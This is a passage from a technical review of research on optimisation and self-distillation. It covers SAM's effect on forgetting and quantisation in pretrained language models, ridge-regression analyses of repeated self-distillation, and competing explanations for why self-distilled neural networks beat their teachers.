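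The largest reported difference between SAM and AdamW was in 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on code. Fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 in the AdamW model and 0.1 in the SAM model, so SAM reduced forgetting by 80%. SAM helped least when the models were fine-tuned on instruction data, possibly because that text was closest to the pretraining text. Its advantage grew with the number of pretraining tokens.

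Before fine-tuning, the SAM models had a similar or worse pretraining loss on held-out text, so they were more robust without being any better on new data of the same kind. Watts and colleagues also compared models with equal pretraining loss, to check whether SAM had simply slowed training down and so worked like early stopping. SAM still led to less forgetting. However, the main comparison used equal numbers of tokens, so SAM had about twice the computation.

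The simpler changes also reduced forgetting, although the settings that reduced it most did not give the lowest pretraining loss. Forgetting kept falling as the peak learning rate rose beyond the value that minimised pretraining loss. Annealing over 20% of the training steps gave the lowest pretraining loss, while annealing over 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the least forgetting.

Quantisation gave similar results. At 24 billion tokens, storing the weights in 4 bits raised the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and 0.08 with SAM. At the highest token counts, the rise was two to three times smaller with SAM than with AdamW. Models trained with SAM also withstood random noise better.

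Watts and colleagues then measured κ along the fine-tuning direction for models fine-tuned on code. κ rose with the number of pretraining tokens, but more slowly with SAM, and it was lower at higher peak learning rates. The second-order formula usually overestimated forgetting, especially for AdamW models after long pretraining, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction. Even so, these results are more direct evidence that curvature plays a role than any correlation between sharpness and test error, because κ measures curvature along the path the weights took.

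### A model with a billion parameters

To reduce the computation, Watts and colleagues also tried using SAM only during annealing. In the small models, this kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the computation instead of 100%. They then took OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with either AdamW or SAM. The resulting models averaged 43.2 and 42.9 on ten benchmarks.

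They measured forgetting as the drop in this average from 43.2, a starting point that slightly favours AdamW. With SAM, the drop was 31% smaller after fine-tuning on MetaMath (a set of mathematics problems), 22% smaller on a second mathematics set and 35% smaller on instruction data. The result for music is unclear, because Watts and colleagues in one passage describe the SAM model as more robust on all four data sets, but in their conclusion report no improvement on music.

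After 4-bit quantisation, the average fell to 38.9 for the AdamW model and 40.6 for the SAM model. The SAM model's drop was 40% smaller. Most of this difference comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, where the quantised AdamW model scored 21.6 and the quantised SAM model scored 35.2. On the other nine benchmarks combined, SAM reduced the drop by only about 17%. SAM also reduced the drop in the small models, but the 40% figure is a poor guide to its effect on other tasks.

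These experiments cover supervised fine-tuning and quantisation in models of up to a billion parameters. Watts and colleagues leave open whether low curvature also protects a model during reinforcement learning, which often changes the weights in a different way.

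## Self-distillation as added regularisation

Self-distilled students often perform better than their teachers on new data. The teacher computed its predictions from the same training set, so they add no information, and any improvement must come from how the student fits the data. In regression models simple enough to solve exactly, retraining on the teacher's predictions shrinks the fit, some parts much more than others.

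### Shrinking the fit twice

Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimising

|y − Xw|² + λ|w|²,

where each row of X is a training input, y contains the labels and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The singular value decomposition of X splits this into separate problems along perpendicular directions. Each direction has a singular value d, which is large if the training inputs vary a lot along it. If c is the component of the labels in one direction and w is the weight there, ridge regression minimises (c − dw)² + λw². Setting the derivative to zero gives w = dc/(d² + λ), so the prediction is

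dw = c · d²/(d² + λ).

The student is trained on these predictions as its labels. With the same λ, the student multiplies them by the same factor again, so the original label component c is multiplied by [d²/(d² + λ)]² in total.

For example, let λ = 1 and take a strong direction with d² = 9 and a weak one with d² = 1. The teacher's factors are 0.9 and 0.5, and the student's are 0.81 and 0.25. The student loses a tenth of the teacher's fit in the strong direction and half of it in the weak one.

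Whether this helps depends on where the signal is. Suppose the true values have a component of 2 in the strong direction and 0 in the weak one, and label noise adds an independent error of variance 1 to each. A factor f turns a true component s into a prediction with an expected squared error of

(1 − f)²s² + f².

The first term is the bias from shrinking the signal, and the second is the variance from fitting the noise. The table shows the sum of the errors in the two directions.

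| Fit | Strong factor | Weak factor | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| After 1 round | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| After 3 rounds | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| After 4 rounds | 0.59 | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| After 5 rounds | 0.53 | 0.02 | 1.16 |

The first two rounds help because they remove noise from the weak direction while shrinking the signal only a little. Later rounds have hardly any noise left to remove there and mostly shrink the signal. If the signal were in the weak direction instead, even the first round would raise the error, from 2.06 to 2.97. The student does better than the teacher only if the data suit a penalty that shrinks weak directions more than strong ones, and the teacher's penalty was too weak.

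Flatness plays no part in this, because the Hessian of the ridge loss, 2(XᵀX + λI), depends on neither the weights nor the labels.

### Why a larger penalty is not the same

Raising λ also shrinks weak directions more than strong ones, but in the example, one round of self-distillation gives a lower error than any single ridge fit. The best single fit, at λ = 3, keeps 0.75 of the strong direction and 0.25 of the weak one, with an error of 0.875. Self-distillation at λ = 1 also keeps 0.25 of the weak direction but keeps 0.81 of the strong one, which lowers the error to 0.863.

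As the penalty λ grows, the ratio of the strong direction's factor to the weak direction's approaches the ratio of their d² values, which is 9 here, but never exceeds it. Each round of self-distillation multiplies the ratio by 1.8, so it reaches about 10.5 after three rounds and keeps growing.

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, proved a more general version for nonlinear functions. They look for the smoothest function whose mean squared training error is at most ε. The solution is a weighted sum of basis functions, each with an eigenvalue that plays the role of d². Each student trains only on the previous model's predictions, with the same ε. These targets shrink each round, so the effective penalty grows.

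Their theorem says that the coefficients of basis functions with small eigenvalues shrink faster than the others. None of them reaches exactly zero at first, but some become negligible, so each round leaves fewer usable basis functions. Let r be the root-mean-square size of the labels divided by √ε. For two eigenvalues μₖ > μⱼ, the ratio of their shrinkage factors after t fits is at least

[(r − 1 + μ_min/μⱼ) / (r − 1 + μ_min/μₖ)]ᵗ,

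where μ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. The bound holds for up to (r − 1)/κ fits, where κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. It guarantees the direction of the effect but not much of its size. With r = 100 and eigenvalues of 9 and 1, it covers 11 fits and guarantees a ratio of only about 1.1.

Self-distillation cannot be repeated indefinitely, because once the mean squared target falls to ε, the zero function is within the tolerance and every later student predicts zero everywhere. In Mobahi and colleagues' example with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, self-distillation first improved the fit and then flattened it too much, and the solution collapsed after the fourth fit. Self-distillation also has no effect when the teacher fits its labels exactly, because its predictions are then the same as the labels.

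### Mixing in the true labels

In practice, the student usually trains on a mixture of the teacher's predictions and the true labels, with mixing weight ξ on the predictions. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, show that this prevents the collapse. If a = d²/(d² + λ) is the ridge factor and fₜ is the total factor after t rounds, then

fₜ₊₁ = a · [(1 − ξ) + ξfₜ].

For a fixed ξ below 1, the factors settle where fₜ₊₁ = fₜ. Solving for that value gives

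f = d² / [d² + λ/(1 − ξ)].

This is an ordinary ridge factor with the penalty λ/(1 − ξ). With λ = 1 and ξ = 0.75, repeating self-distillation indefinitely gives the same result as a single ridge fit with λ = 4. The limit is zero only at ξ = 1, where the student trains without the true labels.

With a fixed ξ between 0 and 1, repeated distillation therefore converges to the same solution as ridge regression with a larger penalty, so in the limit it cannot beat a well-tuned ridge fit. Any advantage over ridge regression must come from stopping after a few rounds or changing the weights between rounds. Borup and Andersen also found that convergence usually takes fewer than ten rounds.

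They derived a formula for the weight that minimises the error on a validation set. Ridge predictions are linear in the labels, so the student's predictions lie on a straight line between those of the teacher and those of a student trained without the true labels. The best weight gives the point on this line closest to the validation labels. In their sine-wave example, further rounds hardly changed the fit after one round with the best weight.

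### A separate weight for each round

Das and Sanghavi showed in 2023 that one round of self-distillation can beat the best-tuned ridge fit on some regression problems. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, asked how much the gain can grow with more rounds if each round has its own weight ξ. They allowed ξ to be any real number, including values below 0 or above 1.

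Self-distillation is more flexible than ridge regression, which has only one adjustable number, λ, to set the factors in every direction. A round of self-distillation adds a second, ξ, by changing the factor a to a[1 − ξ(1 − a)], and each further round adds another. In the two-direction example, the ideal factors are 0.8 and 0, which give an error of 0.80. One round achieves them with λ ≈ 0.49 and ξ ≈ 3.05. The true labels then get a weight of about −2.05, so the student moves past the teacher's predictions, away from the noisy labels.

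Pareek and colleagues proved that if the inputs span r directions with distinct singular values, r rounds of self-distillation are enough to reach the ideal factor in every direction. Their analysis assumes that the labels follow a linear rule plus noise, and it measures error at the training inputs rather than at new ones. They also constructed problems in which the signal lies in a single direction while the noise affects all r. On these problems, the error of the best ridge fit is at least 0.98r times that of r rounds of self-distillation.

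They prove a similar gap between r rounds and one round, but with a much smaller constant. The error after one round is at least about 0.0019r times the error after r rounds, so the theorem guarantees that r rounds beat one only when r exceeds about 517.

Self-distillation, with any number of rounds, does no better than a well-tuned ridge fit in two cases. The first is when all the singular values are equal, because neither method can then treat the directions differently. The second is when the true coefficients have the same size in every direction, because the ideal factors then already have the ridge form. When singular values are distinct but close together, the ideal weights can become very large.

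Pareek and colleagues tested two rounds of self-distillation on three public regression data sets, choosing the settings on validation data. On Air Quality, the test mean squared error was 2.01 for ridge regression, 1.99 after one round and 1.06 after two. Two rounds also did best on Airfoil, but self-distillation did not improve results on the third data set, which covers appliance energy use. The weights for Air Quality were −0.9 and −16.2, far outside the usual range of 0 to 1, so a practitioner who tried only the usual values would have missed the improvement.

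### Why the best weight can be negative

Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, explain when negative weights help. They consider a single round in which teacher and student use the same λ. Let R(λ) be the teacher's mean squared error on new data. They prove that the student with the best ξ has a strictly lower error than the teacher at every λ where the slope R′(λ) is not zero.

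The proof depends on a link between self-distillation and the penalty. In each direction, training on the teacher's predictions alone changes the factor from a to a², a change of

a² − a = −λd²/(d² + λ)².

This is λ times the derivative of a with respect to λ. For small ξ, self-distillation therefore has the same effect as a small change in the penalty λ, an increase if ξ is positive and a decrease if it is negative. A positive ξ helps when the teacher's error falls as λ rises, because the penalty is too weak, and a negative ξ helps when the error rises with λ, because the penalty is too strong. The best ξ therefore always has the opposite sign to R′(λ), the derivative of that error.

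For larger ξ, the student continues in a straight line while ridge regression follows a curve, which is how the student can reach fits that no single λ produces. The error is quadratic in ξ, so the best weight and the resulting error have simple formulas:

ξ* = −λR′(λ)/(2D), and student's error = R(λ) − λ²R′(λ)²/(4D).

Here D is the mean squared difference, on new data, between the teacher's predictions and those of a student trained only on the teacher's predictions. The formulas also hold for the average error in the two-direction example.

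| λ | Teacher's error | As λ rises, the error | Best ξ | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | falls | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.875 | is stationary | 0 | 0.875 |
| 9 | 1.26 | rises | −1.14 | 0.84 |

At λ = 9, the teacher shrinks the signal too much. The negative weight undoes part of this shrinkage by exaggerating the difference between the labels and the teacher's predictions, so self-distillation here reduces regularisation instead of adding to it.

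The theorem assumes very little about the data. The labels need not follow a linear rule, and the new data may come from a different distribution than the training data. The result also extends to kernel ridge regression, which fits nonlinear functions. However, the theorem requires D to be above zero and ξ to take its best value for the new data, which nobody knows in advance. Dang and colleagues estimate this value from the training data with a form of cross-validation that needs no held-out examples. They prove that, if new data come from the same distribution as the training data, the estimate converges to the best value as the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion.

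Beating a teacher with a poorly chosen λ is easier than beating ridge regression with the best one. At the best λ the slope is zero, so self-distillation gains nothing there, although a student at some other λ may still do better than any ridge fit. In the example, the students at λ = 1 and λ = 9 both beat the best ridge fit. Dang and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this to happen:

D < ½λ²R″(λ) at the best λ,

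where R″ is the second derivative of the error. In the example, D is 0.211 and the right-hand side is 0.258, so the condition holds.

It also held on two of their four real data sets, BlogFeedback and Air Quality, the same two where self-distillation beat the best ridge fit. On Communities and Crime, and on CIFAR-10 with features from a pretrained ResNet-18, it only matched that fit. For those data sets, self-distillation is useful in practice for correcting a bad choice of λ. For example, with uncorrelated inputs, five examples per feature and a signal twice as strong as the noise, a fit with almost no penalty has an error about 2.7% above that of the best ridge fit. By their formula, the best student of that teacher has an error within 0.01% of the best ridge fit's.

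### The best possible shrinkage

Ridge regression is one of many methods that multiply each direction by a factor that depends on its singular value. Others include gradient descent stopped after a fixed number of steps and principal components regression, which keeps the strongest directions and discards the rest. *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur, 2026) compares self-distillation with this whole family.

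Their main theorem assumes a linear rule with independent noise and lets the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion. The inputs have the same variance in every direction except s "spikes", which each have a different amount of extra variance. The signal lies partly along every spike and partly outside them. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, s rounds of self-distillation reach the lowest error on new data that any method in the family can achieve, and fewer rounds cannot. With no spikes, a well-tuned ridge fit is already optimal.

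Unlike ordinary self-distillation, the optimal procedure needs a different penalty for the teacher and for each of the s rounds, and exactly s of these s + 1 penalties are negative. In the spiked model, self-distillation with the same penalty throughout is strictly worse than the optimum. Lecoiu and colleagues also show that the optimal fit is a weighted sum of s + 1 ridge fits with different penalties. One could therefore compute it without a teacher or student, which suggests that the benefit comes from a more flexible choice of factors and not from anything special about learning from predictions.

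A second theorem covers more general patterns of variance and is closer to normal practice. It shows that, with one fixed positive penalty and well-chosen weights, self-distillation approaches the lowest error achievable with any continuous shrinkage function as the number of rounds grows. This is consistent with Borup and Andersen's finding that many rounds lead back to ridge regression, because they kept ξ fixed, while here it can differ between rounds and take any real value.

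Lecoiu and colleagues used only synthetic data in their experiments. The table shows the largest reduction in error they calculated, relative to the best ridge fit, over a range of spike strengths. The calculation uses the ideal settings, so it leaves out any added error from estimating them.

| Spikes | Features per example | Largest reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 44.55% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.78% |
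| 2 | 7 | 29.53% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 12.31% |

The gains were larger when there were more features than examples. The two one-spike rows use the same signal and noise strengths, so the difference between them comes from the number of features per example. The two-spike rows also differ in signal and noise strength. A method that is optimal within this family may still do worse than methods outside it, such as the lasso, which can set individual coefficients to zero.

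### From ridge regression to deep networks

Deep networks show some of the same behaviour. Mobahi and colleagues ran more than ten rounds of self-distillation on image classifiers, without mixing in the true labels. Accuracy on the training labels fell over the rounds, while test accuracy rose and then fell, as the theory predicts. Networks that stopped training early at the same training loss had different test accuracy from the self-distilled ones, which is consistent with the argument that self-distillation does more than loosen the fit to the training labels. Borup and Andersen's method for choosing the mixing weight did about as well as the best fixed weight from a grid search when they tested it on a ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10.

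These results are consistent with added regularisation, but the proofs depend on three properties that deep networks usually lack. One is squared loss, which makes the fitted function linear in the labels. Cross-entropy removes this linearity, although Mobahi and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall with it. Squared loss also gives the student's problem the same curvature for every ξ, and the problem always has a minimum. With cross-entropy, a negative ξ gives the wrong classes negative target probabilities, and the loss can then fall without limit if there is no penalty on the student's weights.

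The proofs also assume fixed features, so the directions and their singular values stay the same from teacher to student and only the factors change. Very wide networks trained with small steps come close to this, because they behave like kernel regression with a fixed kernel. Ordinary networks learn their features during training, so a student may end up with different directions as well as different factors. The CIFAR-10 experiment of Dang and colleagues does not test this possibility, because it applies ridge regression to features that a network had already learned.

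A ridge problem with a positive penalty has a unique solution, so if teacher and student use the same penalty, they differ only because their labels differ. A deep network, however, can fit the same labels in many ways, and a student that starts from new random weights would differ from its teacher even if it trained on the original labels. The student's better test accuracy may therefore have causes other than shrinkage.

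## Other explanations of self-distillation in neural networks

Researchers have proposed explanations other than shrinkage for the better test accuracy of self-distilled networks. These lead to different predictions about repeated rounds, wrong labels and the curvature of the loss, and experiments have tested some of those predictions.

### How much students improve

*Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) brought the effect to wide attention. Its students started from new random weights and, in the runs shown here, trained only on the teacher's predictions. The table gives the test error of four DenseNets on CIFAR-100 over successive rounds.

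| Weights in the network | Teacher | First student | Second student | Third student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25% | 17.61% | 17.22% | 16.59% |
| 16.1 million | 17.69% | 16.62% | 16.44% | 16.72% |
| 22.4 million | 17.16% | 16.26% | 16.30% | 15.5% |
| 50.4 million | 16.87% | 16.13% | 16.13% | not trained |

Every first student beat its teacher, but the later gains were irregular. Retraining the smallest first student with a different random seed changed its error from 17.61% to 16.95%. This 0.66-point difference is larger than all but one of the changes between successive students in the table. On CIFAR-10, where the teachers' errors were already below 7%, students beat their teachers for five of eight networks and did slightly worse for the other three.

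Pham and colleagues suspected that some reported gains came from poorly trained teachers. Mobahi and colleagues, for example, had reported an improvement from 80.5% to 81.3% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, while Pham and colleagues' smaller ResNet-18 reached about 95.6% without distillation. Their students still improved on these stronger teachers. On CIFAR-100 with strong data augmentation, accuracy rose from 78.22% to 80.71%. The table shows accuracy over three rounds of self-distillation on CIFAR-10 with a mixing weight of 0.5, averaged over three runs, and the accuracy of the same networks trained with SAM, which explicitly seeks flat minima.

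| Network | Augmentation | Teacher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 95.57% | 95.84% | 95.60% | 95.59% | 96.25% |
| ResNet-18 | Strong | 97.15% | 97.40% | 97.36% | 97.38% | 97.42% |
| VGG-16 | Ordinary | 94.39% | 94.50% | 94.26% | 94.16% | 95.02% |
| VGG-16 | Strong | 96.19% | 96.49% | 96.36% | 96.39% | 96.61% |

Pham and colleagues also tried mixing weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which makes 12 settings. The first student beat its teacher in 11 of them, but accuracy rose in every round in only two. The first-round gains were at most 0.30 points. The standard deviation between runs was often about 0.1 points, so chance could explain the smallest gains but probably not the larger ones. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy in each run, which makes all the figures slightly optimistic.

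Furlanello and colleagues obtained larger gains by averaging the predictions of several generations. But Pham and colleagues found that such an ensemble did worse than one with the same number of networks trained independently on the labels. The review *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2020) reports the same result from earlier work. The reason may be that averaging helps most when networks make different mistakes, and Pham and colleagues found that students' outputs moved closer to their teachers' with each generation.

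### Learning the teacher's features as well

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, propose that a student learns its teacher's features in addition to its own. They start by observing that a network can often recognise an object from any one of several features. For example, a car's wheels, headlights or windows may each be enough to identify it.

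Their worked example has two classes with two features each. Both features of the correct class are clearly present in 80% of images, and only one is in the other 20%. Early in training, a network learns one feature for each class, and its random starting weights determine which. This is enough to classify all the images with both features and half of those with one, which together make up 90% of the training set. These images then contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn the other features, so it memorises them. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training images but only 90% on test images.

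The teacher's predictions can pass on a feature that the student would otherwise miss. Images often contain faint traces of another class's features, such as a car headlight that looks a little like a cat's eye. A teacher that has learned to detect cats' eyes gives the car a slightly higher probability of being a cat, and the student has to detect the same feature to reproduce that probability. The student also learns one feature per class from its own random start, so it misclassifies a new image with a single clear feature only if both it and its teacher learned the other feature. The chance of this is one in four, compared with one in two for a single network, so test error falls from 10% to 5%.

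Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer convolutional networks. If a fraction μ of the images have only one clear feature, a single network has an error of about 0.5μ, which self-distillation reduces to at most 0.26μ. An ensemble of independently trained networks has almost no error, and a single student can learn nearly all of the ensemble's features.

Their experiments support the idea that images can be classified correctly in several ways. They trained networks on the output of an intermediate layer of a ResNet, using either all of its channels or only a quarter of them. For one architecture on CIFAR-100, using a quarter of the channels lowered the accuracy of single networks from 76.09% to 72.47%, but lowered an ensemble's accuracy only from 80.33% to 79.58%. The ensemble could apparently combine features that its members had learned separately.

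The size of the gains fits the two-feature model less well. In that model, self-distillation should give about half the improvement of distilling a large ensemble, but in the six CIFAR-100 networks tested, it gave between 66% and 93% of the improvement from distilling an ensemble of ten. For a ResNet-34, accuracy averaged 71.66% for single networks, and was 73.14% after self-distillation and 73.74% after distilling the ensemble. Real images have more than two features per class, so the model need not match these figures, but some of the benefit could come from any soft labels, whatever features the teacher has learned.

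Allen-Zhu and Li also tested kernel models, whose features stay fixed during training. Self-distillation improved only 3 of the 13, which suggests that learning new features matters. However, they compared each kernel student with the best of ten single models and each neural network student with the average of ten, which exaggerates the contrast.

### Is the test with repeated rounds fair?

Pham and colleagues argue that if students add features to those of their teachers, as the multi-view explanation holds, accuracy should keep rising over repeated rounds of self-distillation. It mostly did not, and they conclude that the explanation may be insufficient.

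Pham and colleagues' experiment tests an extension of the theory rather than the theorem. The theorem covers a single round of self-distillation, and its student starts from a network already trained on the true labels, so it has features of its own. Pham and colleagues' students started from random weights and trained on the labels and the teacher's predictions together. Such a student may fail to learn some of its teacher's features, or may learn few that the teacher lacks.

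Even if features did accumulate perfectly, the gains would shrink quickly. In the worked example, the error would fall from 10% to 5%, then to 2.5% and 1.25%, because each new network has an even chance of supplying a missing feature. Pham and colleagues' first ResNet-18 student gained 0.27 points with ordinary augmentation, so the second should gain about half that, 0.13 points, which could easily go undetected in three runs.

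With ordinary augmentation, accuracy fell in the second round in all six settings, rather than just improving by less, and often ended at about the teacher's level or below it. Noise between runs could explain some of these falls but probably not all. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence against a simple accumulation of features, though not against the claim that the first student benefits from its teacher's features.

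Repeated rounds can also work better on other tasks. In *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2020) trained ten generations of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 using only the teacher's predictions, and test accuracy generally rose. Together with Furlanello and colleagues' results, this suggests that later rounds help more on CIFAR-100, where there are more errors left to correct.

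### Averaging out wrong labels

If some training labels are wrong, a teacher's predictions can be better targets than the labels. Similar images tend to get similar predictions, so the prediction for a mislabelled image partly reflects the correct labels of images like it. Das and Sanghavi study this setting in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023).

*Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) gives a formula for a simplified classifier with K classes. Let e be the label given to an image, written as a 1 for that class and 0 for the others, and let ē be the average label of all training images with the same true class. After t fits, counting the teacher's as the first, the prediction is

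pᵗe + (qᵗ − pᵗ)ē + (1 − qᵗ)/K,

where the last term is the same for every class. The constants p and q depend on the data and the regularisation, with 0 < p < q < 1. Each fit reduces the influence of the image's own label faster than that of its class.

For example, suppose there are ten classes, p = 0.5, q = 0.9, and 20% of the cat images are labelled "dog". For one of these mislabelled images, the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 0.59 and "cat" 0.33. The first student gives "dog" 0.38 and "cat" 0.47, so it classifies the image correctly even though it was never trained on the right label for that image.

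The same formula predicts no gain in accuracy on the training images when all the labels are correct, because the average label of a class is then the same as each image's own label. Further fits only make the predictions less confident. Averaging labels is therefore a plausible explanation for gains on data with many wrong labels, but an unlikely one for most of the gains on CIFAR, which Allen-Zhu and Li treat as having essentially no label noise.

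### A different amount of smoothing for each image

Soft labels may help even when the original labels are right, because they discourage overconfidence. Label smoothing does this without a teacher, by giving the correct class a target of, for example, 0.85 and sharing the remaining 0.15 among the other classes. Zhang and Sabuncu interpret self-distillation as label smoothing with a different target for each image, so that ambiguous images get softer labels than typical ones.

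To test whether these differences matter, they matched the average amount of smoothing. They gave the teacher's predictions a weight of 0.4 and adjusted the temperature until the average target for the correct class was about 0.85, which requires an average teacher probability of 0.625 for that class. A clear image with a teacher probability of 0.9 would then get a target of 0.96, and an ambiguous one with 0.35 would get 0.74.

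Zhang and Sabuncu compared self-distillation with ordinary label smoothing that softened labels by the same average amount. Self-distillation did better in every comparison, with ResNets and DenseNets on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and a set of bird photographs, so the average amount of softening is not enough to explain the benefit. But they did not tune the settings of any method, so the results do not show how large the difference would be if each were tuned.

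They also devised "Beta smoothing", which needs no separate teacher. It draws random amounts of smoothing and applies the larger amounts to images on which a running average of the network is less confident. It divides the probability not given to the correct class equally among the wrong classes, so the labels contain no information about which classes resemble one another. Beta smoothing beat ordinary smoothing in all but one comparison, but usually did worse than self-distillation.

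An earlier experiment by Furlanello and colleagues helps explain that shortfall. They trained some students on the teacher's predictions after shuffling the probabilities of all classes except the most probable one. This preserves the teacher's confidence but destroys the information about similar classes. They trained other students on the true labels, weighting each image by the teacher's confidence. The table gives the average test error of the four DenseNets on CIFAR-100.

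| Training targets | Average test error |
|---|---|
| True labels (the teachers) | 17.49% |
| True labels, weighted by the teacher's confidence | 17.39% |
| Teacher's predictions, other classes shuffled | 17.11% |
| Teacher's predictions | 16.50% |

Shuffling kept about two fifths of the improvement, and weighting kept about a tenth. Much of the benefit therefore seems to depend on which wrong classes get higher probabilities from the teacher, as Hinton and colleagues had argued for ordinary distillation. These fractions are rough because the results for one of these students varied considerably with the random seed.

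Zhang and Sabuncu's results also suggest that raising the temperature is a simpler alternative to repeated rounds. Their later generations made less confident and more varied predictions, and a higher temperature can produce both effects directly. A single student trained at a well-chosen temperature gained much more than the best of ten generations at a temperature of 1. Accuracy stopped improving at about 2.5, where the variation between images also levelled off, although predictions kept getting softer at higher temperatures.

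### Less noise, fewer steps

Soft labels can also make training faster. Suppose that 70% of a certain kind of image belong to class 1 and the rest to class 0. Each label is either 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while an ideal teacher always gives the target 0.7. Both kinds of target average 0.7, but the teacher's add less noise to the gradient.

Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, work this out for generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. In logistic regression, the gradient for one example is the prediction minus the target, multiplied by the input. If the student predicts p̂ and the true probability is p, the average squared difference from the label is

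(p̂ − p)² + p(1 − p).

When the target is the ideal teacher's prediction, the only remaining term is (p̂ − p)². Xie and colleagues prove that SGD converges to the same solution with either target, but that the averaged weights vary less around it when the student trains on the teacher's predictions. They conclude that distillation speeds up optimisation rather than improving generalisation.

Their account predicts that distillation speeds up training most where labels are most uncertain. In one test, they trained a small GPT-2 language model on the predictions of a medium-sized one, using subsets of text that differed in how hard the next word was to predict. On every subset, the distilled model needed fewer steps to reach a given validation loss, and the reduction was largest on the least predictable text.

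The proofs assume a student that sees fewer inputs than its teacher. In self-distillation, teacher and student have the same best fit. The same formulas then imply that the gradient noise at that fit disappears and the student converges faster, but to a copy of its teacher, so it is no more accurate. A deep teacher that has nearly memorised its labels also gives targets very close to them at a temperature of 1, which leaves little noise to remove. Faster optimisation could still help a student that stops training early, but it cannot by itself explain why students become more accurate than teachers that have already converged.

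### Students that fail to match their teachers

A student that reproduced its teacher's predictions perfectly would have the same test accuracy. Any improvement must come from differences between their predictions, and these differences are large. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, trained students only on their teachers' predictions and measured agreement, the share of images that both networks assign to the same class.

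With a small LeNet-5 network on handwritten digits and plenty of additional images, the student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images and did no better than it. With a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, they agreed much less often, and the student did better than its teacher. Adding synthetic training images raised agreement, though it stayed below 80%, and lowered the student's test accuracy towards the teacher's.

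Stanton and colleagues then looked for the cause in a ResNet-20. Students agreed with their teachers on only about 77% of test images, and on 79% of the augmented training images after 300 epochs. Training for 5,000 epochs raised agreement on those training images to only 83%. The student had enough capacity, because the teacher's own weights would have given a perfect match.

To see whether training could find those weights, Stanton and colleagues started students at mixtures of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With up to 25% of the teacher's weights, training ended in a different basin of the loss surface and the student's agreement with the teacher stayed low. With 37.5%, training reached the teacher's basin and agreement was nearly 100%. Starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference. The researchers conclude that difficult optimisation is a key reason for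 the mismatch.

These results make it less plausible that the student copies every feature from its teacher, which is one reason why features might not accumulate over rounds. They also show a limit of Xie and colleagues' models, in which the student always reaches the best fit. However, when the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, and therefore much more accurate than a single student, higher agreement went with slightly higher accuracy, so the results do not show that a poor match is good in itself. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and the student's performance.

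### Are students better because they are flatter?

A student that ends in a different basin from its teacher could also end at a flatter minimum. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) gave early evidence for this in *Be Your Own Teacher*, but with a different kind of self-distillation. They attached extra classifiers to a network's earlier layers and trained them to match its final classifier, so teacher and students were parts of the same network.

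They then added Gaussian noise to the weights of two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, one with this method and one without. As the noise grew, the self-distilled network's training accuracy stayed high, while the other network's fell steeply. This test measures flatness directly, but its result depends on how the weights are scaled, because the noise has a fixed size. They did not compute the Hessian's trace or λmax.

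The extra classifiers may also have mattered more than distillation. The ResNet-18 reached 77.09% accuracy with ordinary training, 78.38% when the extra classifiers learned only from the true labels, and 78.64% with self-distillation. In the three deeper ResNets compared, self-distillation likewise added only 0.2 to 0.3 points over training the extra classifiers on labels alone. The noise test compared self-distillation only with ordinary training, so it cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of the extra classifiers.

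Pham and colleagues measured curvature in separate teachers and students. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the first student had a lower Hessian trace and λmax than its teacher, and both measures fluctuated around the first student's values in later rounds. Test accuracy followed a similar pattern, usually rising in the first round with little further improvement in later ones. They propose flatter minima as the explanation.

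Their other results cast doubt on flatness as the cause. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the first student was more accurate than its teacher but sharper by both measures.

| ResNet-18 on SVHN | Test accuracy | Trace | λmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95.23% | 197.53 | 9.24 |
| Round 1 | 95.94% | 205.79 | 11.20 |
| Round 2 | 95.67% | 98.62 | 8.30 |
| Round 3 | 95.17% | 271.71 | 12.87 |

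The second student was by far the flattest, with less than half the first student's trace, but it was less accurate. The third was the sharpest and the least accurate, so the results are mixed. Four networks are too few to establish a trend, but the first student shows that self-distillation can raise accuracy without lowering the trace or λmax.

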